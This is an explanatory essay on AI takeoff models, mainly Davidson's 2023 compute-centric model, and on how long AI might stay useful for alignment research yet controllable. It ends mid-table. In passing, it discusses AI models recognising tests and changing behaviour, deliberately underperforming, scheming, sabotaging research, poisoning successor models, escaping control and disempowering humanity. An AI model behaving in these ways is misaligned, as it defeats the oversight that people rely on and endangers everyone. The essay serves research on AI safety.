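# How long useful but controllable AI would last, according to models of AI takeoff

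## What is a takeoff model, and what has it to do with alignment research?

Takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once it does much of the work of improving itself. They use assumptions about computer chips, spending and research productivity to calculate how long AI would take to go from automating part of human cognitive work to automating all of it, and how fast it would advance after that. This whole period is called the takeoff. Tom Davidson published a detailed takeoff model in 2023 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and has since built others with colleagues at the research organisation Forethought.

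Takeoff models are relevant to a plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI systems would do much of the safety research. The plan needs AI that is good enough at research to help but still weak enough for people to control. Nobody knows how long AI would stay in that range, but takeoff models give an indirect answer by estimating how fast AI would pass through it.

### Alignment research and the plan to hand it over

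The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue goals that match what people want. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unsolved and says that developers have no clear method for training models that reliably do what they intend. Company leaders admit this, including one quoted in the paper as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

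The worry is mostly about future systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). It is also getting harder to check whether a model is aligned, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

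*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment research into three kinds. Empirical research means running experiments, for example to find out which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment test. Conceptual research means working out what developers should aim for and how they could measure it. The third kind is direct work on a particular system, such as auditing its training data. Empirical research needs nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over both at about the same time. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress to train on.

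The plan to hand this work to AI dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike discussed this strategy in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety in 2024, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in their safety plans.

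The main argument for using AI to do alignment research, rather than leaving it to people, is that people would be too slow. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, expects developers to put unprecedented amounts of AI labour into making AI more capable. If alignment research still moves at a human pace, it will fall behind, and developers will soon have systems they cannot control unless they hold back a great deal.

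There is some evidence that AI can do parts of alignment research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight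 hours each.

Both experiments gave the agents a number to increase. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the hardest part of the problem has no such number, because nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very advanced AI. Researchers have to rely on proxies, and mistakes would be harder to spot in a huge body of AI-written work than in human work. Researchers could become convinced that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

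Some people reject the plan because they think AI labour will be either unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, go further, as Carlsmith reads them, and think that humans would first have to enhance their own intelligence.

### The alignment window

The alignment window is the time from when AI becomes substantially useful for alignment research until it becomes too capable for people to control. Before the window opens, people do nearly all the research. After it closes, a misaligned AI could sabotage the research or take power, and people could not stop it.

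Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is nearly the same idea. It is the zone in which AI can radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem but does not yet have the option of disempowering humanity. Cotra's "crunch time" is also close, but it may start earlier. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* defines it as the potentially short period in which AI can dramatically accelerate AI research and is not yet wholly beyond human control. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about an unlucky ordering in which AI is superb at AI research but poor at everything else, including alignment research. Crunch time would then begin before the alignment window opened.

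When the window closes depends on people as well as on AI. It is harder for a system to escape control if its developers monitor it closely and keep their computers secure, so better countermeasures keep the window open longer. As Carlsmith points out, there may also be no window, because the ability to disempower humanity might arrive together with the ability to help, or before it.

AI could keep doing alignment research after the window closes, but by then it could also take over, and people would be relying on it to choose not to. Carlsmith calls this period the "spicy zone". While the window is open, people can be wrong about an AI's motives and still keep control.

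Cotra says the window would have to last at least six months or a year, without relying on a drastic slowdown. If AI went from some threshold of general ability to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time, and the plan would fail.

### Why the length of takeoff matters for alignment

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) lists "Time for high-impact alignment work" among several reasons to care about the speed of takeoff. Before developers build AI that threatens humanity's existence, they might build similar AI that does not yet pose that threat. Alignment work on those systems should be especially valuable, because they are closer in structure and behaviour to the dangerous ones than earlier systems are. Other things being equal, a faster takeoff leaves less time for this work.

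Davidson's reason differs slightly from the one behind the hand-over plan. In his argument, researchers study the intermediate systems, while in the hand-over plan those systems also do research themselves. Both are reasons to want the intermediate period to be long, although a system might well be worth studying before it can usefully do research.

Davidson also lists a drawback of a slow takeoff. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff brings that AI sooner, because the weaker systems along the way do more to speed up research. So a longer takeoff can come with less time overall.

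### Chips, money and software

Takeoff models treat progress in AI as the product of a few measurable inputs. In Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, there are three: the money developers spend on computation, the amount of computation each dollar buys, and the quality of the software, meaning the algorithms for training AI. Multiplied together, they give the effective compute of a training run:

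effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The first factor measures better ideas on the same scale as more chips. If one arithmetic operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, one chip running the newer software achieves as much as ten running the older. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that in one year spending triples, chips give 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, and software becomes twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.3 × 2, or about eight, which is a little less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). These figures are only illustrative.

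Effective compute stands in for capability, on the strong simplification that the more of it goes into training an AI, the more tasks the AI can do. Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that all later ideas only reduce the amount needed. It does not treat training data as a separate input or cover the discovery of a wholly new kind of algorithm.

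Some models let all three inputs grow. Others hold the stock of chips fixed to estimate how far software could improve alone. Researchers look at software separately because it can improve faster than hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years.

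### The feedback loop

In a takeoff, unlike in ordinary technical progress, AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more able ones, and these improve the software further. Chan and colleagues note that older technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But people still did most of the work between one improvement and the next. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

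The loop is already partly in place. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still set the overall direction. As long as people do some of the steps, the rest of the process has to wait for them. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing much of the code. Davidson's 2023 model represents this by splitting research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows.

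The models use a standard tool from economics, the semi-endogenous growth model, to estimate how much progress a given amount of research brings. In this model, more researchers bring faster progress, though doubling their number may not double the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, because people make the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more effort. Economists have found this pattern in computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

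With human researchers, the two forces have roughly balanced each other. That can change when the researchers are software. Suppose 100 researchers take one year to double the efficiency of AI software, and the next doubling takes 50% more work, or 150 researcher-years. A team of 100 humans would need 18 months for it. If the researchers are AIs, the first doubling lets the same chips run 200 of them, so the second doubling takes nine months and progress speeds up. But if ideas get harder to find faster, and the second doubling takes 300 researcher-years, even 200 AIs need 18 months and progress slows down. (The example leaves out duplicated work and any growth of the team during a doubling.) The feedback loop exists in both cases, so its existence alone doesn't settle whether AI progress would explode.

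### Capability is not the same as economic impact

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two meanings of "takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is about how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff runs from AI having a significant effect on the world to AI transforming it at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Economic output is the usual measure of impact. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they gave them priority. There must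 also be enough chips to run an AI in place of every worker on those tasks. A task counts even if nobody has deployed AI to do it.

The two kinds of takeoff can happen at different times. Regulation or caution might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. Physical limits also matter, because a house needs bricks however much thinking goes into building it. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed as they were. In his most extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly takes over.

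The alignment window depends on capability takeoff, because an AI company can use a new system for its own research long before the system visibly affects the economy. The window could open and close before that effect appears. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he considers his framework most reliable for capabilities and warns that economic signs may not appear until long after dangerous abilities do.

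### The two thresholds that the models lack

A takeoff model produces dates and growth rates. It can estimate when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, or when the economy will be growing by 30% a year. Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will be superhuman at deception, or when a misaligned AI could kill everyone. It also doesn't include a date when AI becomes useful for alignment research. His main measure of takeoff is the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, and he calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary.

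To estimate the window of useful but controllable AI from a takeoff model, someone has to choose two thresholds that the model doesn't supply, one for usefulness and one for danger, and measure the time between them. Two people who accept the same trajectory can get very different windows if they choose different thresholds.

If progress accelerates, lowering the usefulness threshold lengthens the window more than raising the danger threshold by the same factor. For example, effective compute might be growing tenfold a year when AI first becomes useful, and tenfold every five weeks when AI becomes dangerous. Lowering the usefulness threshold by a factor of ten would then add a year or more to the window, while raising the danger threshold by a factor of ten would add about five weeks.

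## How long does the 2023 compute-centric model give from partial to full automation?

Davidson's 2023 simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, gives a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks (20%-AI) and AI that could automate all of them (100%-AI). For AI research tasks, the median is a little over four years. These intervals are the model's closest equivalents to the alignment window, though neither pair of milestones marks the window's start and end.

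The model grew out of Bio Anchors, an earlier report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly by comparison with the human brain. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Bio Anchors assumed that software and chips improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, they improve faster when people spend more on research, and faster still when AI does some of the research. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an online version whose parameters anyone can change.

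The 20% starting point is a compromise between 5% of tasks, which a single application such as driving could account for, and 50%, by which point AI might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's $100 trillion of yearly output goes to human labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

Takeoff time in the model is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from 20%-AI to AGI. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

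### The gap in effective compute

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times (4 OOMs) as much effective compute as training 20%-AI, meaning AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. In his central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, 10³² FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be enough to train 20%-AI, and 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough to train AGI.

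The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements that big might cover the gap, which would make it about 5 orders of magnitude. Trends also suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks with about 4 orders of magnitude less training than others, and tasks in the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

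Data on brain size suggest a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held far beyond the observed range, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which is probably enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Davidson translates this into 1 or 2 OOMs of training compute.

There is also a practical reason to expect a small gap. The tasks in a job depend on each other, so a firm usually has to reorganise the work before a machine can take over a fifth of it. Davidson only counts a task as automatable if firms could make these changes within a year. An AI that firms could adopt that quickly may have to be almost as capable as one that could do the whole job.

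In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of a draft objected to how Davidson combined this evidence. The reviewer argued that the gap depends on how much harder the hardest useful task is for AI than the easiest one. AI went through the whole human range in Go before it could start on many other tasks, so the range within one kind of ability is little guide to the spread between kinds. At best, such comparisons each give a minimum for the gap, and the reviewer thought the largest minimum should be used instead of the average. That would make the gap wider and takeoff longer.

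The objection looks right about the brain evidence. Davidson partly concedes it in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, noting that comparisons of brain size treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. The argument about reorganising jobs still holds because it gives a reason to expect a small gap, not just a lower limit on its size.

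### Crossing the gap with human effort alone

Davidson calculates the speed by adding the growth rates of software, computation per dollar and spending. He does this first in a toy model where people build ever better AI but only use it for demonstrations, so it never helps with research. The demonstrations still affect investors, who at some point "wake up" to AI's potential, and spending starts to grow faster. In the full model this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

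He sets the growth rates after the wake-up as follows:

- **Software** doubles about every 2.2 years. In the past, each doubling of cumulative research spending seems to have produced about 1.25 doublings of software, and he expects cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year.
- **Computation per dollar** doubles about every three years at first. Chip research has paid off much better, with about five doublings for each doubling of cumulative spending. But a sudden rise in the yearly budget takes years to make much difference to the cumulative total.
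- **World spending on AI chips** also doubles about every three years. Davidson bases this on the chip industry's past growth, the time it takes to build a factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime.

These rates add up to a little over 0.3 OOMs a year at first. Davidson uses about 0.4, and chip progress does speed up over time. Developers can also put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single training run, which raises the total to about 0.7 OOMs a year until the share reaches its limit. If the larger share covers 1 OOM of a 4-OOM gap, the other 3 OOMs take about eight years at 0.4 a year. A 2-OOM gap would take two or three years, because the larger share would cover half of it.

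The full simulation includes delays that the toy model leaves out, such as the time new chip designs take to reach production and researchers duplicating each other's work. With these delays, and with AI still not helping, takeoff lasts about 12 years.

### What AI automation adds

When the simulation includes AI's help with research, the 12 years fall to about five. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, the human researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and research output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, which raises output further, but the human half becomes a bottleneck that limits this extra gain.

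According to Davidson, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³. The power of three comes from his best guess about how severely the remaining tasks limit output. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. These immediate effects shrink later as ideas get harder to find. The full model also has inputs that neither people nor AIs can replace, such as laboratory equipment and computing power for experiments.

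The last part of automation matters much more than the first. Davidson reports how fast things are improving at various times before 100%-AI arrives, taking the median across his simulations:

| Years before 100%-AI | Doubling time of software (years) | Doubling time of computation per dollar (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Together, software and chips contribute about 0.2 OOMs a year ten years before the end of takeoff and about 2.5 OOMs a year one year before it. These totals are derived from Davidson's figures and are rough, because the two medians added together may not come from the same simulation. They also leave out spending. Still, they suggest that most of a multi-year takeoff would feel like ordinary progress. Someone who considers AI useful for alignment research only when it is close to full automation would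 get a window of about a year, even if takeoff lasts five.

### From one scenario to a range

The five-year figure comes from a single best guess for every parameter. Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. The median takeoff was about three years.

The median takeoff is shorter than five years for two reasons. First, Davidson excluded random draws that combined easy AGI with a wide gap, because they implied that the AI of the time could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which it plainly couldn't. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, in some draws AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins. This shortens the median by another year.

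Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement for things the model leaves out. All the figures below assume that full automation happens by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulated, whole economy (years) | Simulated, AI research (years) | Adjusted, whole economy (years) | Adjusted, AI research (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
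| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The adjustments widen the range in both directions. Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Otherwise, he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because it takes time to gather training data, put AI to work and move people to new tasks. He made no allowance for a deliberate slowdown, and he described his probabilities as still "massively in flux".

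A set of slides on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimates the time by dividing the gap between partial and full automation by the speed of crossing it. A gap of 3.5 OOMs at 1.3 OOMs a year takes a little under three years. Neither the gap nor the speed is known to within a factor of two. With aggressive assumptions, 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year takes six months, and with conservative ones, 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 16 years.

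### Why AI research takes longer than the whole economy

AI takes longer to get from 20% to 100% of AI research than from 20% to 100% of the whole economy, even though AI research is easier to automate. This is mainly because AI reaches 20% of AI research earlier, so that period includes some years of slower progress. Davidson's post gives several reasons why AI research should be automated early: there is plenty of code to train on, the work mostly happens on computers, and AI developers know their own tasks best. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of the tasks in AI research and be making that research about 1.8 times as fast.

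The AI-research figure is the better guide to the alignment window. As Cotton-Barratt argues, running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capabilities experiments, and much less of that skill is needed for accounting or plumbing. If the window opened at 20% of AI-research tasks and closed at 100%, it would last 4.3 years at the median of the simulations, or five years by Davidson's adjusted estimate. These derived figures depend entirely on the chosen end points, and Davidson expects AI to be able to disempower humanity somewhat before it can do every task in the economy.

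They also involve a slight mismatch, because Davidson's "AI research" includes designing better chips. An AI company could automate all of its own research while people elsewhere were still designing and testing hardware, in which case full automation of AI research, excluding hardware, would come sooner.

### Why easier AGI means a shorter takeoff

Davidson's median requirement for training AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, was about 300 billion times the largest training run at the time. Because many people considered this too high, he repeated the simulations with a median of 10³¹. The median date for automating the whole economy moved from 2043 to 2034, and takeoff became shorter as well:

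| | Median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole economy, median (years) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Whole economy, 90th percentile (years) | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| AI research, median (years) | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| AI research, 90th percentile (years) | 14.6 | 9.1 |

One reason is that the gap between 20%-AI and AGI can't be wider than the distance from today's systems to AGI. If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude away, the gap has to be small.

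The other reason is that if AGI is easy to build, takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's AI chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap in a year or two just by using more of the existing chips. In 2023 Davidson thought the share could rise by 3 to 4 OOMs, and he expected this room for growth to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030. If AGI is hard to build, most of that room is gone before takeoff starts.

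Assuming easier AGI shortens the median time from partial to full automation of AI research by only about seven months, compared with 14 months for the economy. In the fastest tenth of simulations, the time for AI research hardly changes (1.7 years instead of 1.6). Easier AGI would therefore bring the alignment window much closer, but would shorten it by less than the drop in the headline takeoff figures.

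At the other extreme, Davidson's post reports that it's hard to get the model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needs at least 10³⁸ FLOP. AI was already improving fast at the time, so if ten more years at that pace or faster aren't enough to get from 20% to 100% automation, AGI must be very hard to build.

If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a narrower gap shortens takeoff but delays AGI. When Davidson narrowed the gap in the model, takeoff became two years shorter and 100%-AI arrived three years later. For alignment, that would give human researchers more time beforehand but less time with capable AI helpers.

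### From AGI to superintelligence

Unless people choose to go slower, Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at practically all cognitive tasks. The main reason is that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Under his central assumptions, the world would have enough chips to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time someone trained the first one. By comparison, tens of thousands of people were working on the software of leading AI systems when he wrote.

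Davidson puts the recent doubling time of AI software at roughly a year. Even a tenfold increase in research effort would cut that to about five weeks if progress sped up in proportion to effort. He expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less, since AGIs would also work without rest and might think much faster than people. Chips would be improving quickly too, because AI would have been helping to design them for years.

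He lists several things that could slow this down. Further software progress may be much harder by then, and researchers may have to wait for large experiments or for training runs that take months. If AGI needs less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few chips to run many copies. He still expects superintelligence within a year in these cases, although he presents this as an implication of the framework and says it was not his main focus.

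If people could stay in control until superintelligence arrived, the derived window of four to five years would grow by less than a year. Whether progress would be this fast depends on the returns to software research, which Davidson and others later studied in more detail.

### Reviewers' objections

The model's estimate depends on AI improving smoothly as effective compute grows. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubted this and would not have been shocked if a new trick took AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Such a trick adds a new ability, which the reviewer thought a measure of how efficiently algorithms use computation would miss.

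The reviewer also thought the model undervalues new algorithms at large scales. The model treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on computation. But when researchers compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network, they found that the advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern continued from the training runs of the time up to 10³⁶ FLOP, the model would undervalue this one improvement by a factor of about 150. In orders of magnitude, that is more than half of Davidson's best-guess gap, and the reviewer expected further improvements of this kind every five to ten years.

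Other criticisms point towards a slower takeoff. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Kannegieter, 2023) gives five reasons to expect later dates: worsening training data, AI's weakness at abstract reasoning, exaggerated economic growth, inefficient research and a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Kannegieter's claim that there was no evidence of language models performing any kind of abstraction is now hard to reconcile with the AI agents that have since designed and run alignment experiments at Anthropic.

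Kannegieter's argument about research efficiency is more serious. Davidson assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2 to the power 0.7). Kannegieter cites studies with much lower estimates. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the number of researchers would speed progress up by only 7%. This change alone moves full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the model's best-guess settings. In Davidson's own tests, this parameter was the third most important for the length of takeoff, after the difficulty of AGI and the size of the gap.

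In a reply under Kannegieter's review, Davidson accepted that his penalty might be too small but gave reasons why figures from human research could be misleading. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average researcher gets worse, so extra money seems to buy little progress. Extra copies of an AI would be as good as the first. He added that if large teams are that inefficient, companies could run fewer copies at higher speed, which would make the boost from AGI even larger. On his account, a heavy penalty might delay AGI and make progress more sudden once it arrived.

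Kannegieter also questioned what "automate" means. Firms replace workers when it's profitable, even if the machine does the job worse. Suppose a trader costs a bank $100,000 a year and earns it $150,000. An algorithm that earns $140,000 with no salary to pay is more profitable. Cheap, mediocre AI could therefore reach the 20% mark well before AI could do anything demanding, and the time from 20% to 100% would be longer. The 20% mark would then be too early a start for the alignment window, because AI that saves money on routine work may not be useful for alignment research.

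Davidson himself raises one of the better arguments for a slow takeoff. AI took decades to go from weak human play to the best human play in chess, Go and draughts, so it seems rash to expect it to cross the human range in most valuable work within ten years. He answers that investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly, that those programs didn't help to improve themselves, and that the range from amateurs to champions is wider than the range among people paid for their skill. He leaves the question open and calls it very important.

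### How the 2023 assumptions have aged

The draft's reviewer asked for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Enough has happened since that review to judge some of the model's inputs, but not its estimate of takeoff.

The assumption about software now looks too slow. Davidson used a doubling time of 2.5 years for progress before the wake-up and called it conservative, since most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. The slides put algorithmic progress over the previous decade at about 0.4 OOMs a year, which means a doubling every nine months. With that rate in the toy model, a 4-OOM gap would take about four and a half years instead of eight, even with no help from AI. (This is a derivation that keeps Davidson's other growth rates and still lets the larger share of chips cover 1 OOM.)

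AGI also looks easier to build than Davidson's median implied. In his simulations, the economy is fully automated in 2043, which would place 20% automation of AI research in the late 2030s. But AI was already leading about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic by August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Leading work at one company differs from being able to automate tasks across the field, but this difference in definition probably doesn't explain a gap of more than ten years. The results for 10³¹ FLOP therefore seem a better guide than those for 10³⁶, and they give a shorter takeoff.

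Part of the explanation may be that AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson estimated that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude and bring full automation forward by about five years. This option was off in the draft the reviewer read, and the reviewer urged Davidson to turn it on. Developers have since made long reasoning standard in their best models.

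Spending has moved the estimate the other way, toward a longer takeoff. Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could do 6% of the world's cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. At the time, investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars. It has since reached hundreds of billions a year, and the surge began while AI's revenues were still tiny compared with $3 trillion. This brought AGI closer, but it also left less room for the rapid growth in spending that would have shortened takeoff. If no room were left, the toy model's estimate would rise from eight years to ten. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand and did not model why companies invest. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, credits Epoch AI's later model, GATE, with a better account of how money from AI automation pays for more chip factories.

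The changes probably make the window shorter than the 2023 medians, because faster software has a larger effect than the earlier rise in spending. If August 2026 counted as the 20% point for AI research, the median date for full automation of that research would be the end of 2030 in the original simulations and spring 2030 in the ones with easier AGI. In one simulation out of ten, it would arrive by spring 2028. These dates are derived by adding the model's durations to a starting point measured in a different way, and they still assume the slow software progress of 2023.

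## When does AI become useful for alignment, and when does it become too dangerous?

Davidson chose 20% and 100% automation only to measure takeoff, so defining the alignment window requires separate thresholds. Depending on which thresholds are chosen, the same takeoff can give a window of six years or six months, or no window.

### Where the window could open

The earliest candidate for when AI becomes useful for alignment is the point in Davidson's model when AI could readily automate 20% of AI research tasks. This point is easy to find in the simulations, and by one measure Anthropic had passed it by August 2026. But any 20% of the tasks counts, and automating the first 20% may not help alignment researchers much.

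Visible economic effects would probably come too late. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly become able to kill everyone before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output.

A more informative candidate is AI that does most research engineering (coding and running experiments). *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes and criticises a plan that starts with such AI. Under this plan, developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests of alignment, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Each generation of agents then helps to check the next, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

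By the engineering standard, the period of useful but controllable AI has probably already begun. Anthropic reports that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged by May 2026. They succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier.

The models are less good at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

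A later candidate is AI that can run an alignment project from start to finish. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith imagines systems that propose and criticise ideas, choose and run experiments, and interpret the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sets a higher bar. He uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People might still supervise it. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and could then help with the rest of the problem.

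An AI might be capable of alignment research before anyone can get it to do the work. There may be too few good examples to train it on, developers may not put in the effort, or the AI may deliberately perform worse than it can. The window of useful but controllable AI therefore opens only when people can safely use the ability, which may be some time after the AI acquires it.

### Where the window could close

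Davidson believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, which makes 100%-AI a rather late end point. In his post on the model, he gives a rough estimate of when the danger could begin. He expects AI to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, of the economy's cognitive tasks before it can disempower humanity, partly because people will be trying hard both to make money from AI and to stop it from gaining that power.

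These percentages are Davidson's judgement, not an output of the model. He gives them when explaining why he sees only about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity while it still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. He calls that 15% especially shaky. The model can't produce a better estimate because it can't predict when AI will have situational awareness (understanding what it is and whether people are testing it) or superhuman skill at deception. Davidson says only that these abilities are plausibly correlated with things the model does predict.

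Full automation of AI research is another possible end point. Chan and colleagues describe two ways it could contribute to a loss of control. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them, and a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. These are reasons to expect weaker oversight as automation proceeds, but they don't imply that AI could overpower everyone as soon as it replaces the last human researcher. Full automation is still a useful end point for calculations, because the models can estimate when it will happen and progress may become very fast soon afterwards.

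Carlsmith's "sweet spot" ends when AI systems have some way of disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of working despite people's precautions. He doesn't tie this point to a particular level of capability. AI could help postpone it by repairing insecure software and watching for AIs that have escaped control. But Carlsmith doubts that such precautions would be enough to contain superintelligent agents, so superintelligence is about the latest defensible end point.

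A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety* argues that the most capable AI a company could control if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it would control in practice. Companies will also differ in how capable an AI they can control, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. AI could therefore become too dangerous at a careless company while it is still controllable at a careful one.

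### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the thresholds matter. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do all of the economy's cognitive tasks requires 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of them. Under the simplifying assumption that the share of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points.

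If AI becomes useful at 20% and dangerous at 85%, the window spans 65 points, or 3.25 OOMs. If AI becomes useful only at 50%, the window spans 35 points, or 1.75 OOMs. Dividing by the speed of progress gives the length in years:

| Useful at | Dangerous at | Width of window (OOMs) | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at 1 OOM a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
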